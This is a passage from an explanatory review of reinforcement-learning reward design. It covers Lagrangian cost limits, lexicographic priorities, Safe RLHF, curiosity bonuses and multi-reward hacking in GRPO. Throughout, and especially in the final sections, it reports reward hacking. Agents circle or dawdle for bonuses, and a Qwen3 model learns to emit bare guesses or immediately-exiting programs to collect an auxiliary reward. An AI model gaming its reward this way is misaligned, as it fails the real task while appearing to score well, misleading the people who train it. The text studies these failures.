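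The advantage of a limit is clearest when the designer misjudges the size of the reward. If X earns 20 instead of 10, the switching point moves from 1.6 to 5.6, and an agent with a fixed weight of 2 changes from Y to X. A multiplier would rise to 5.6, so the agent would still follow X in only 20 per cent of episodes and the average cost would not increase. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots with a multiplier, similarly argues that under fixed penalties, training may continue to favour high-reward runs that exceed the cost budget.

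*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) was an early use of this method with deep networks. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks, agents trained on reward alone got high returns but violated the safety limits. Agents trained with Lagrangian methods stayed within the limits more consistently than those trained with CPO, an alternative method, according to *Physical AI* (2026).

### Strict priority needs a tolerance

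An agent with strict priorities doesn't need a limit. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives the agent a separate Q function for each objective, because a single reward number can't in general express such priorities. The agent keeps every action whose value for the first objective is within a tolerance, τ, of the best. It then narrows these to the actions within τ of the best among them for the second objective, and so on down the list.

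The tolerance is necessary because learned values are only estimates. Suppose two routes are equally safe, but the agent estimates their costs at 0.500 and 0.501. With no tolerance, it would always take the first route, even if the second earned twice as much. With a tolerance of 0.01, it would treat them as tied. But with a tolerance of 2.5, the agent in the example above would treat X and Y as tied on cost and choose X.

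Skalse and colleagues proved that their method finds the right policy if the tolerance τ is smaller than the smallest true gap between the values of two actions. Designers usually can't know that gap in advance. If τ is larger, small losses on the top objective can add up over an episode to as much as τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss can reach 1.

In their second family of algorithms, strict priorities work much like constraints. The agent improves the first objective until it stops getting better, then uses Lagrange multipliers to hold it within τ of that level while improving the next. The agent finds the limit itself, which is useful when a designer wants a system to be as safe as possible but doesn't know what level of safety is achievable.

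The results of three safety tests were mixed. In the first, the agent controlled a cart with a pole on it and was penalized for leaving a safe region. Among the safer agents, the value-based version earned the most reward. In the second, a grid with unsafe squares and random movements, the same version was the safest but never earned any reward. The policy-based versions were about as safe as most competing methods and earned the most reward. In the third, a car had to cross a busy junction, and every algorithm crashed about as often as a car that moved at random. The lexicographic agents still learned to reach their destination more often. The researchers call this failing gracefully, but it is worrying in a car, because strict priority on safety doesn't make an agent stop when it can't find a safer option.

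Strict priority can also forbid too much if it is applied literally. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the example of a robot that puts "don't kill" above every errand. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so the robot might refuse to drive at all. A tolerance would let it drive, but someone would have to decide how much risk of death to tolerate, and strict priority seemed to avoid that kind of judgement.

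Some rewards called lexicographic do not enforce a priority. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose scientific ideas, using five primary checks and four secondary ones. If an idea passes at least four primary checks, its reward is the number of primary checks it passes. Otherwise, the reward is the total number of checks it passes, primary and secondary. By this formula, an idea that passes all five primary checks gets 5, while one that fails two of them but passes every secondary check gets 7.

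### Safe RLHF and constrained RLHF

These methods came to language models through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score well on it. People want answers to be both helpful and harmless, but these goals can conflict. For example, a full answer to a question about how to become a serial killer is both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal.

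Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each answer safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. The workers agreed with one another in 69.0 per cent of cases for helpfulness and 66.5 per cent for safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave one overall preference. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the safety data. The cost model scores harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero.

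Safe RLHF aims for every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, the method limits the average cost instead and adds a margin to control how often harmful answers occur. Without the margin, nine answers with a cost of −1 would offset one with a cost of 8.

Starting from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, they ran three rounds of training. Before the second and third rounds, they looked for new prompts that produced harmful answers. Human labellers judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca's answers harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's. Human judges also rated the final model more helpful. Each round added new prompts and new human judgements, so the improvement can't all be due to the multiplier.

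A comparison with fixed weights tests the multiplier more directly. The team tried seven weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but did worse than the multiplier when GPT-4 judged the results. The team tried no weights between 2 and 5, so a better fixed weight may exist.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses limits for a different purpose, to stop training from pushing a reward too high. A reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement, and past a certain score, called a *proxy point*, raising the score further makes the answers worse. In the experiments, the language model GPT-2 had to continue everyday conversations. It received one reward for how closely its reply matched the wording of a real one,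 and another for whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers found the proxy points by comparing these rewards with an average of other automatic measures of text quality.

Their best method kept the model as close as possible to its original behaviour while holding each reward *at* its proxy point, so each proxy point works like a set point. The method scored higher than a fixed weighted sum and held up better when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10 per cent too high or too low gave worse results, so the method depends on finding the right targets, which requires some access to the true measure of quality.

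Moskovitz and colleagues also warn about the problem in the X and Y example. Theory guarantees that the average of the policies and multipliers converges, but not that the final policy does. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) develops a method meant to guarantee that the final policy also converges.

### Language models and agents in 2025 and 2026

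Developers now train many language models with GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the group. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) added multipliers to GRPO. They found that rescaling the reward and costs before adding them up worked better than rescaling the total.

Their main test used a model with 3 billion parameters that plans a car's path. They set a limit of 1 per cent of scenes for each of three violations: causing a collision, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. Constrained training raised the share of real test scenes in which the car stayed on the drivable area from 78.9 to 92.8 per cent, and the overall driving score from 0.651 to 0.774. The car made slightly less progress along its route. In artificial scenes that required it to recover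 from mistakes, it stayed on the drivable area only 83 per cent of the time. The 1 per cent limit set in training therefore did not hold in new situations, which counts against treating constraints as a source of *goal robustness*.

They also tried a gate, which set the reward to zero if the car broke any of four rules. The model trained this way scored 0.612 overall, lower than before the training, probably because a zero doesn't indicate which rule was broken or how to improve. OpenAI still uses something similar for safety. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), truly unsafe content earns no reward however helpful it is, but the model can still earn reward by offering a safe alternative.

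Gates also did well in a study of budget limits. Telling an agent its budget is often not enough to keep it within that budget. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT 4.1 mini exceeded its budget in 32.8 per cent of tasks even with explicit information about costs. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), Lamb, Golinski and colleagues trained agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters to complete tasks within limits on steps, tool calls or tokens. They learned a separate multiplier for each budget, because a single one would let an agent exceed small budgets and compensate by staying well under large ones.

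The methods were compared by how far each fell short, on average, of the best success rate within budget. A learned price alone fell short by 7.46 percentage points. Adding a penalty that grew with the size of the overspend cut this to 2.92. A simple gate, which gave no reward when an agent went over budget, fell short by 3.33. No method kept every agent within budget, but giving −1 for any overspend generally made agents keep to their budgets most often. Its shortfall was 6.00, perhaps because the agents became too hesitant near the limit.

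Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, used strict priorities to train a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, on mathematics. Four specialist models served as teachers. The program checks each answer for correctness first, then for three aspects of reasoning, then for conciseness. The teacher for the first check that the answer fails supplies the correction, and the program removes any part of it that conflicts with guidance from a higher-priority teacher. The trained model kept about 90 per cent of the specialists' gains in correctness and sound reasoning, compared with about 57 per cent for the next best method.

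This is a training heuristic, and Jang and colleagues don't claim that it guarantees strict priority. The checks also differ in strictness. An answer has to be fully correct to pass the first check, but on measures with a continuous score it only has to do at least as well as the average answer to the same problem, so if all the answers are verbose, the less verbose ones still pass.

### How limits fail, in machines and in mice

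A multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so the agent has to break the limit to learn it. Lamb and colleagues found that letting agents overspend in training helped. Stopping each attempt at the limit gave a shortfall of 7.56 points, more than twice that of the gate, which let the attempt continue. Wasted tokens do little harm, but a car can't be allowed to learn about collisions by causing them on a public road. One remedy is to block forbidden actions. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a test of clinical agents, combines multipliers with a filter that removes inadmissible actions at every step. This works only for actions that someone has already identified as forbidden.

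A designer could imitate the mice's early caution towards anything new by starting λ high. But every mouse still set off the monster on its first trial, and this mistake did no damage only because the monster was harmless.

**A limit on average cost can allow rare disasters.** Suppose a disaster has a cost of 1,000 and happens once in 2,000 episodes. It adds only 0.5 to the average cost, so a limit of 1 allows it. Even in the X and Y example, one episode in five has a cost three times the limit. A *chance constraint* limits how often an episode's cost may exceed a threshold. If only 5 per cent of episodes may cost more than 1, the agent can follow X 5 per cent of the time, and its average return falls from 6.8 to 6.2. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes successors to Safe RLHF that use high-confidence limits or limits on the whole distribution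 of costs. Other methods apply a limit in every state. A continuous environment has infinitely many states, so this would in theory need infinitely many multipliers. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem.

A limit that applies in every state is closer to how a mouse behaves, because the mouse turns back from the monster in front of it however safe its other trips have been. But the mouse becomes less cautious as it gets used to the monster, while such a limit should stay the same even after a hundred harmless encounters.

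**Gaming the cost model.** The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training too hard against a learned reward model eventually makes answers worse by a more reliable measure. The same should apply to a cost model, which also learns from human judgements, although this is an inference from reward models. The multiplier λ could make the problem worse, because as it rises, so does the pressure to lower the cost score, either by avoiding harm or by finding harmful answers that the cost model misses. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model misclassified about one test answer in seven. Human labels confirmed that the final model was safer, so it had not simply learned to exploit the cost model's errors.

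An animal's threat signal can also be wrong. Mice, for example, largely ignored a monster they had never seen move. But training a language model against a cost score can amount to a search for ways to lower the score while the danger remains, which the mice were not doing.

Some limits are impossible to meet. If the limit in the example were 0.3, even Y would exceed it, and the multiplier would keep rising until the return hardly mattered. Girgis and colleagues avoid an endless rise by making all the weights add up to 1, but an impossible constraint can still end up with almost all the weight. Strict priority avoids this problem because it requires only the lowest cost available, though the agent may then earn nothing, as in the grid with unsafe squares.

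Animals often face demands they can't all meet, and hunger can make them accept more danger. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a comparable algorithm by Wray and colleagues, in which the order of priorities depends on the state and the agent may accept a specified loss on a higher-priority objective. Hunger is a poor model for AI safety, though, because an animal that never leaves its shelter will starve, while an AI system can usually stop and ask for help. A shortage of reward is therefore not a good reason to relax a safety limit.

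When an agent is safely under its limit, the multiplier λ falls and the agent starts to use up its allowance of violations. In a grid world with lava, Girgis and colleagues saw violations rise towards the 1 per cent they had allowed. The method should work this way if 1 per cent is acceptable, but the agent will also use the allowance if the designer chose 1 per cent as a rough guess and hoped for zero.

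A low multiplier also makes the agent slow to react. Suppose X has been harmless for so long that λ has fallen to zero, and its cost then jumps to 3. With the earlier step size, the agent would follow X for eight more batches before λ reached 1.6. Moskovitz and colleagues also saw the opposite problem when the updates had too much momentum, with λ staying high long after the model had met its targets.

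The mice's fading alarm looks much like a falling multiplier. They still fled quickly when the monster charged, and an agent with a separate cost critic could likewise keep predicting a danger after the multiplier had fallen. But a mouse can become alarmed again at any time, whereas in most of these AI systems the multiplier exists only during training and can't rise if the finished model starts to cause harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the model unchanged and sets the trade-off between reward and cost while the model is generating an answer.

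## What goes wrong when curiosity bonuses are added to task reward

Constraints hold an agent back from things it would otherwise do, while curiosity bonuses push it to try things it otherwise wouldn't. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, and an agent that acts at random leaves the first room only once every few million steps. An agent that never earns a reward has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add an *intrinsic reward*, a bonus that the agent computes for itself:

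r = r_task + βr_bonus

Here β is the weight on the bonus. The designer cares only about the task reward, but training pushes the agent to maximise the sum.

### Counting and predicting

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state. After n visits it might be 1/n or 1/√n, so the tenth visit earns 0.1 or about 0.32. Counting doesn't work when the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice. Many systems instead train a model, f, to predict the next observation, and use its squared error as the bonus:

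r_bonus = ‖f(s, a) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ turns an observation into a list of features. Familiar events are easier to predict, so they usually earn less.

A curiosity bonus can help an agent learn a task it would otherwise fail. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. The agent never found the goal when trained on the task reward alone, but with a prediction-error bonus it typically learned to reach the goal every time. Some agents that received no task reward also scored higher than random play in about three-quarters of 48 Atari games. The researchers suspect that this is partly because designers lay out games to lead curious players forward. Curiosity alone may work less well in other environments.

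### The noisy TV

Suppose an agent earns a curiosity bonus for its squared error in predicting a coin toss that comes out as 0 or 1. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time, however long the agent trains. The coin is therefore a permanent source of bonus, as is a television showing static. Researchers call this the *noisy TV* problem.

Burda and his co-authors tested this by adding a TV to their maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently in long runs.

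Randomness in the game's controls can distract an agent even when there is no TV. The same group used a version of Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeats the player's last move at random. An agent with a prediction-error bonus went back and forth between two rooms, because near the doorway it could not predict which room the next step would leave it in. It scored 400, while an agent without the bonus scored 2,497.

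That experiment comes from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a bonus less affected by unpredictable events. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list from the same screen. The bonus is the second network's error, which is large for unfamiliar screens and small for familiar ones. Because the list depends only on the screen, the agent earns no bonus for being unsure which screen will come next. This method, RND, scored 8,152 in the same game, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. It can still fail when the screens themselves are noisy, as *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) found in a small maze.

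### Two wrong values of β

Suppose a robot starts beside a fountain, and a goal worth 50 is 20 moves away along a corridor. Reaching the goal ends the episode. Each move carries an energy penalty of 1, standing still carries no penalty, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The robot gets a curiosity bonus of 1, before weighting, for each unfamiliar square and for each step around the fountain, because the spray never repeats.

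If β is 0.5, entering a new square gives a net reward of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The robot learns to stand still, and its occasional random moves are very unlikely to take it 20 squares down the corridor, so it will probably never find the goal.

If β is 2, each new square and every step around the fountain are worth +1. Circling forever has a discounted value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The trip to the goal is worth about 60 when every square is new and about 23 once they are all familiar, so the robot keeps circling even if it knows where the goal is.

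Once the robot has found the goal, any β up to about 1.23 makes the familiar route better than circling. But to calculate that limit, the designer would have to know how far away the goal is and how much bonus the fountain produces.

### When delay pays

A curiosity bonus can change which policy is best even without a source of endless noise. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, 2024) used a small grid in which an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1. The bonus was β/n, where n was the number of times the agent had visited the same square during the episode.

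With β at 0.02 and γ at 0.995, an agent standing next to the goal for the first time loses 1 − 0.995 = 0.005 by waiting a step. It gains 0.02/2 = 0.01, because staying on its square counts as a second visit. Waiting another step gains 0.0067, which still exceeds the loss. The best policy under the combined reward is therefore to delay reaching the goal.

At this setting, agents without a bonus almost never reached the goal. Agents with the bonus learned to reach it but took 60.5 steps on average, when about 37 were enough. With β at 0.005 and γ at 0.99, waiting no longer had this advantage, and agents with the bonus took 37.3 steps.

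### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. The designer gives every state a fixed number, its *potential* Φ(s), and adds the change in potential at each step:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discounted total of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

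because every term after the first cancels. The total depends only on where the agent starts, so it is the same for every policy and can't change which is best. If episodes end, the potential of the final state has to be zero.

Klassen's 2016 lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrates the theorem with a simulated bicycle. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. If each step towards the goal adds 3 and each step away subtracts 3, a full circle earns no net reward.

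Ng and his co-authors also proved that any other kind of change, except multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Ordinary novelty bonuses fall outside the theorem for two reasons. They reward the agent for reaching a new place but don't subtract that reward when it leaves, so the agent can gain reward by moving in a loop. They also depend on the agent's history. Novelty diminishes during training, but the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*).

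Forbes and colleagues fix this by penalizing the agent later in the episode for each bonus it receives. In one version, a bonus of 0.02 is followed ten steps later by a penalty of about 0.021, which cancels the bonus exactly after discounting. They prove that this leaves the best policies unchanged as long as the bonus doesn't depend on future actions. In the grid, agents trained this way took 37.1 steps.

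A bonus that is always cancelled by a penalty can still help, because the learner notices the bonus before it has learned to expect the penalty. But an agent that learns about the penalty too soon may ignore the bonus before it has solved the task. At the setting where the plain bonus made the agent dawdle, two of the six corrected versions failed to learn to reach the goal reliably.

### Bonuses that drown the task reward, fade or reward danger

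The agents in the grid found the goal, but a plentiful bonus can also stop an agent from discovering the task reward at all. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) built a game in which the agent earned a reward of 1 for every step it spent at a spot near the top of the map. Objects appeared at random places along a corridor at the bottom, so the corridor kept looking new. The RND agent spent its time in the corridor and did worse than an agent with no bonus.

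The same happens in some ordinary games. RND did much better than training on task reward alone in Montezuma's Revenge but much worse in James Bond. Across 61 Atari games, the estimated probability that RND would beat task reward alone was 0.49.

**A bonus can fade too early.** Suppose the bonus is 1/n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a square. If the agent has walked down a corridor 100 times without finding anything, visiting each square again earns less than 0.01. The reward may be just beyond the point where the agent usually turns back. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the disappearing bonus as one of two serious drawbacks of random network distillation (RND).

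Some tasks also need more planning than the bonus encourages. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To finish, the player must leave two easy doors shut and save the keys for the last two. RND's bonus did not outweigh the immediate reward for opening the easy doors, and the agent only rarely found this strategy by chance.

**A novelty bonus can reward danger.** Once the RND agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often began interacting with hazards. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and his co-authors suggest that these dangerous situations still earn a bonus because they are hard to reach and survive, and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

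The training method also gave the agent less reason to avoid dying. Its estimate of future bonuses continued past "game over", so when it died it lost only the time needed to get back to somewhere interesting. This is reasonable in a game that restarts, but a robot destroyed in a fall can't continue exploring.

### Separate values for curiosity and reward

RND lets curiosity bonuses continue after death to avoid discouraging risky exploration. A human player may attempt a dangerous jump to reach a secret room, knowing that the game will restart, but an agent whose future bonuses all end at death might avoid the jump. Task rewards, however, need to stop at death. If they also continued, an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and collect it again.

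A single critic can't easily handle both rules, so Burda and colleagues gave their network two outputs, one for each kind of return, and added them up:

V = V_task + V_bonus

The task reward and the curiosity bonus can then have different discount factors. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a task reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of its size, compared with 61 per cent when γ is 0.999. Raising the task reward's discount factor to 0.999 greatly improved the agent's scores, but raising the bonus's factor as well made them worse.

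The improvement came from treating the rewards differently, not from having two value outputs. When both returns ended at the agent's death and used the same discount factor, one value output did slightly better than two. Separate outputs also don't resolve the conflict between curiosity and the task, because the agent still acts on their sum.

### Rewarding progress instead of surprise

Another approach is to reward improvement in the agent's predictions. The agent should get a bonus if its error in predicting a door falls from 0.4 to 0.2, but not if its error in predicting a coin stays at 0.25, because then it has learned nothing. Researchers proposed this in the early 1990s, but it required a lot of computation with large networks.

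Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use a second network to estimate how large the prediction error would have been before the latest update:

r_bonus = expected earlier error − current error

with both errors on a logarithmic scale. They tested it in a simulated task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, and measured how much of the space of positions and speeds each agent visited. In the noisy version, one of the agent's actions replaced its observation with random numbers.

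| Bonus | Visited without noise | Visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error in features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Rewarding learning progress gave the best coverage with noise but not without it, so it is useful as protection against noise. The bonus is still added to the task reward, and the method doesn't stop an agent from neglecting its task to learn about something irrelevant.

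### Curiosity only where it costs no task reward

Chen and colleagues address neglect of the task with a method called EIPO. It maximises task reward plus bonus, on the condition that the agent earns as much task reward as the best policy trained on task reward alone.

Nobody knows in advance how much that best policy would earn, so EIPO trains a second policy on task reward only and uses it as the standard. A Lagrange multiplier, α, adjusts the balance:

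r = (1 + α)r_task + r_bonus

If the curious policy earns less task reward than the other policy, α rises and the task counts for more. In the game with the distracting corridor, α fell for about the first half-million steps while the agent explored, then rose after the agent had found the reward.

Across the 61 Atari games, EIPO had a 0.65 probability of beating training on task reward alone, compared with 0.49 for RND. It still did about as well as the best version of RND in the games where curiosity was most useful. It also had a 0.59 probability of beating a method that reduced the bonus on a fixed schedule. Such a schedule suits most games but not all. In Carnival, α fell late in training, giving curiosity more weight, and the score jumped.

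EIPO's advantage was less consistent with an older prediction-error bonus in place of RND. The condition also protects only what the task reward measures, so the agent can still jump over skulls if doing so doesn't lower its score.

### Exploration bonuses for language models

Language models often face sparse rewards too, because many training methods score only the final answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to make language models explore, including intrinsic rewards. It also describes an important difference from games: when a model writes an answer, each new state is the text so far plus the next token, so all the randomness comes from the model's own choices.

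The model can therefore create its own noisy TV by writing improbable text. *CDE* (2025) gives a bonus for surprising answers but warns that, without limits, training may favour improbable, poor-quality text or never settle on a good policy. It caps the bonus at |r|/κ, a fraction of the task reward's size. If κ is 4, the bonus is at most 0.25 for a correct answer worth 1 and zero for a wrong answer worth 0.

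*Count Counts* (2025) adapts visit counts to reasoning and reports that giving bonuses to too many tokens makes training unstable and encourages aimless exploration. Its filters keep bonuses that span several neighbouring tokens and discard isolated spikes. In mathematics problems without tools, the filters also discard bonuses on any Python code the model writes, because the code can't run and is only noise.

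Other methods differ mainly in how they measure novelty. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses the model's internal activations, and *ExTra* (2026) uses the distance between numerical summaries of sentences. Under either measure, an old idea in new wording could count as novel.

*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds a term based on the model's uncertainty about its next token. The term is capped and shrinks as that uncertainty falls. The paper reports substantial improvements, even when the model gets many attempts at each problem.

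In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model can consult textbooks while solving problems. It earns a bonus for successfully using the tool, but only if its final answer is correct:

r = r_task + βₙ × (bonus if the answer is correct)

This removes the incentive to look things up and then answer badly. But a model that could have solved the problem alone still earns more reward by opening a textbook, much as the agent in the grid earned more by delaying. The designers reduce this problem by changing βₙ during training and giving less credit to clearly unproductive lookups.

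If the curiosity bonus is given only for correct answers, it is always zero on a problem the model has never solved, so it can't help the model find a first solution. Montezuma's Revenge was also hard because the agent started out with no task reward to learn from, but the bonus helped there because the agent received it before earning any task reward.

### Novelty in the brain

Dopamine responses to novelty also fade with exposure. In the model by Wang and colleagues, the novelty response makes options with variable rewards more appealing. As the response fades, an animal playing a slot machine loses interest, even though the payouts are still just as unpredictable.

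Most of the AI systems above add the bonus to the reward, so the agent also learns to value whatever leads to the bonus. In the model, the added appeal influences choices without becoming part of the reward. This might avoid some of the lasting distortion in learned values, but the appeal could still fade before the animal finds anything worthwhile.

Novelty also makes animals cautious, as it did the mice that kept retreating from a strange object. The RND agent near the skulls had a bonus for approaching novelty but no comparable signal for avoiding it. If a designer added a threat critic like the one the mice seem to have, both signals would be strongest in a new place, and their relative weights would determine whether the agent entered.

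## How adding rewards together can defeat the main one

A curiosity bonus can distract an agent from its task because the bonus is easier to earn than the task reward. The same can happen when every reward measures something the designer wants. For example, someone training a language model to do mathematics may want answers that are correct, tidy and short. Programs can check the final number, the layout and the length, but no single check covers everything that makes an answer good. Developers therefore use several rewards at once and often just add them up.

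### Grading answers against one another

The trouble depends partly on what the training method does with the total. GRPO, short for *group-relative policy optimisation*, has no critic. It compares each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of the whole group of answers to the same prompt, often eight or 16:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage, A, is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose one of eight answers is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

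Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward. If the correct answer earned 0.01 instead of 1, the advantages would be the same. This is harmless with one reward, but it matters when a designer tries to make one reward count for less than another.

### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let J(π) be the training reward that a policy π earns on average, and J*(π) the reward it would earn if the designer could measure what really matters. The two rewards are a *hackable pair* if there are policies π and π′ such that

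J(π) < J(π′) but J*(π) > J*(π′)

In CoastRunners, π could be finishing the race and π′ circling the lagoon.

Nearly all pairs are hackable in this sense. If policies may act at random, the only exceptions are pairs whose rewards rank all policies in the same order and pairs in which one reward never varies. A designer therefore can't use the definition to identify which rewards will cause trouble in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower test that compares the trained policy with a base policy, such as the model before training.

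*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) applies the original definition of reward hacking to a combined reward. Under this definition, hacking occurs if any policy that maximises the combined reward does worse on the true reward than some policy with a lower combined reward. This can happen even when each separate reward is sound, because the fault lies in how they combine.

### An easy reward beats a hard one

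Li and colleagues studied this in a small model with a main reward, such as correctness, and an *auxiliary* reward, such as brevity. Each reward is either 0 or 1. The learner can aim for correctness, aim for brevity, or do nothing useful.

With probability η, an answer is both correct and brief, whichever of the two it aimed for. Otherwise, aiming for brevity always earns the brevity reward alone. Aiming for correctness earns the correctness reward alone with probability ρ, and nothing if the attempt fails. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the chances are:

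| Result | Aim for brevity | Aim for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Brief only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Correct only | 0 | 0.81 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.09 |
| **Average sum of rewards** | **1.10** | **1.01** |

The whole difference comes from the 9 per cent of attempts at correctness that fail. Aiming for brevity never fails.

Li and colleagues proved that GRPO will settle on the easier reward if the rule for combining the two rewards is *symmetric*, meaning that swapping them gives the same result. The rule must also give more reward for one success than for none, and at least as much for two as for one. As long as η and ρ are both below 1, the probability of aiming for brevity approaches 1 wherever training starts. In one simulation, the learner began by aiming for correctness 45 per cent of the time and for brevity 5 per cent. The probability of aiming for correctness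 rose at first, then fell, and the probability of aiming for brevity passed 99 per cent after about 10,000 updates. If the designer valued correctness nine times as much as brevity, the true score would end near 0.19, although 0.83 was achievable.

This is partly unsurprising, because a designer who adds the two rewards equally makes a short wrong answer worth as much as a long correct one, and the learner takes the easier way to earn reward. The theorem also shows that no other formula of this kind helps if it treats the two rewards alike, and neither does starting from a policy that mostly aims for correctness. However, the theorem describes the average update, not the random groups of real training, and it doesn't establish how long the takeover will last. For some values of η and ρ, the simulation needed a million updates, while the team's language models trained for 500.

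### A model that learned to guess

The same thing happened to language models within 500 steps. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. They gave the auxiliary reward to any answer shorter than 200 tokens in one test, and to any negative final answer in another, to imitate a faulty grader. The correct answer was negative for only about 5 per cent of the problems. The scores below are for *pass@4*, the share of new problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts.

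| Training reward | Pass@4 with brevity reward | Average length in tokens | Pass@4 with negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × auxiliary | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Lagrangian | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 |
| Auxiliary reward only if correct | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

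When trained on the equal sum with a brevity reward, the model stopped working problems out and wrote only a guess. On a single attempt it was right 20.7 per cent of the time and brief every time, for an average total of about 1.21. The model in the last row averaged about 1.14. The guesser scored higher because the optimiser worked correctly on the wrong objective.

*Correlated Proxies* suggests comparing a trained model with the untrained one. By that measure, the guesser wouldn't count as hacking, since it scored 0.220 and the untrained model scored 0.076. But that baseline is low, probably because answers were limited to 512 tokens and the untrained model often ran out of room. The negative-answer reward left the model worse than it was before training.

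The Lagrangian result is weaker evidence against constraints than it looks. Li and colleagues required at least half the answers to earn the *auxiliary* reward but set no minimum for correctness, which is the constraint a designer worried about correctness would have chosen. Once the model met the auxiliary target, the multiplier fell to zero within about 20 steps and training continued on correctness alone. The model still didn't recover, which suggests that a brief period under the wrong reward can be hard to undo.

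The failure also appeared in programming. When the auxiliary reward went to programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, too fast for any correct solution, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.593 to 0.108, and many of its programs exited immediately. A larger version of Qwen3, with 30 billion parameters, withstood the faulty negative-answer reward for most of its training, but its accuracy then collapsed to 0.044, compared with 0.708 when correctness was the only reward. With a brevity reward, the same model ended at 0.579, so it lost some accuracy but still attempted the problems.

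### Why a smaller weight may not help

Giving brevity a smaller weight may not be enough. In the small model above, weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity make aiming for correctness worth 0.83 and aiming for brevity worth 0.19, so the weighted sum ranks correctness higher. But Qwen3-4B still collapsed with these weights when the auxiliary reward was for brevity.

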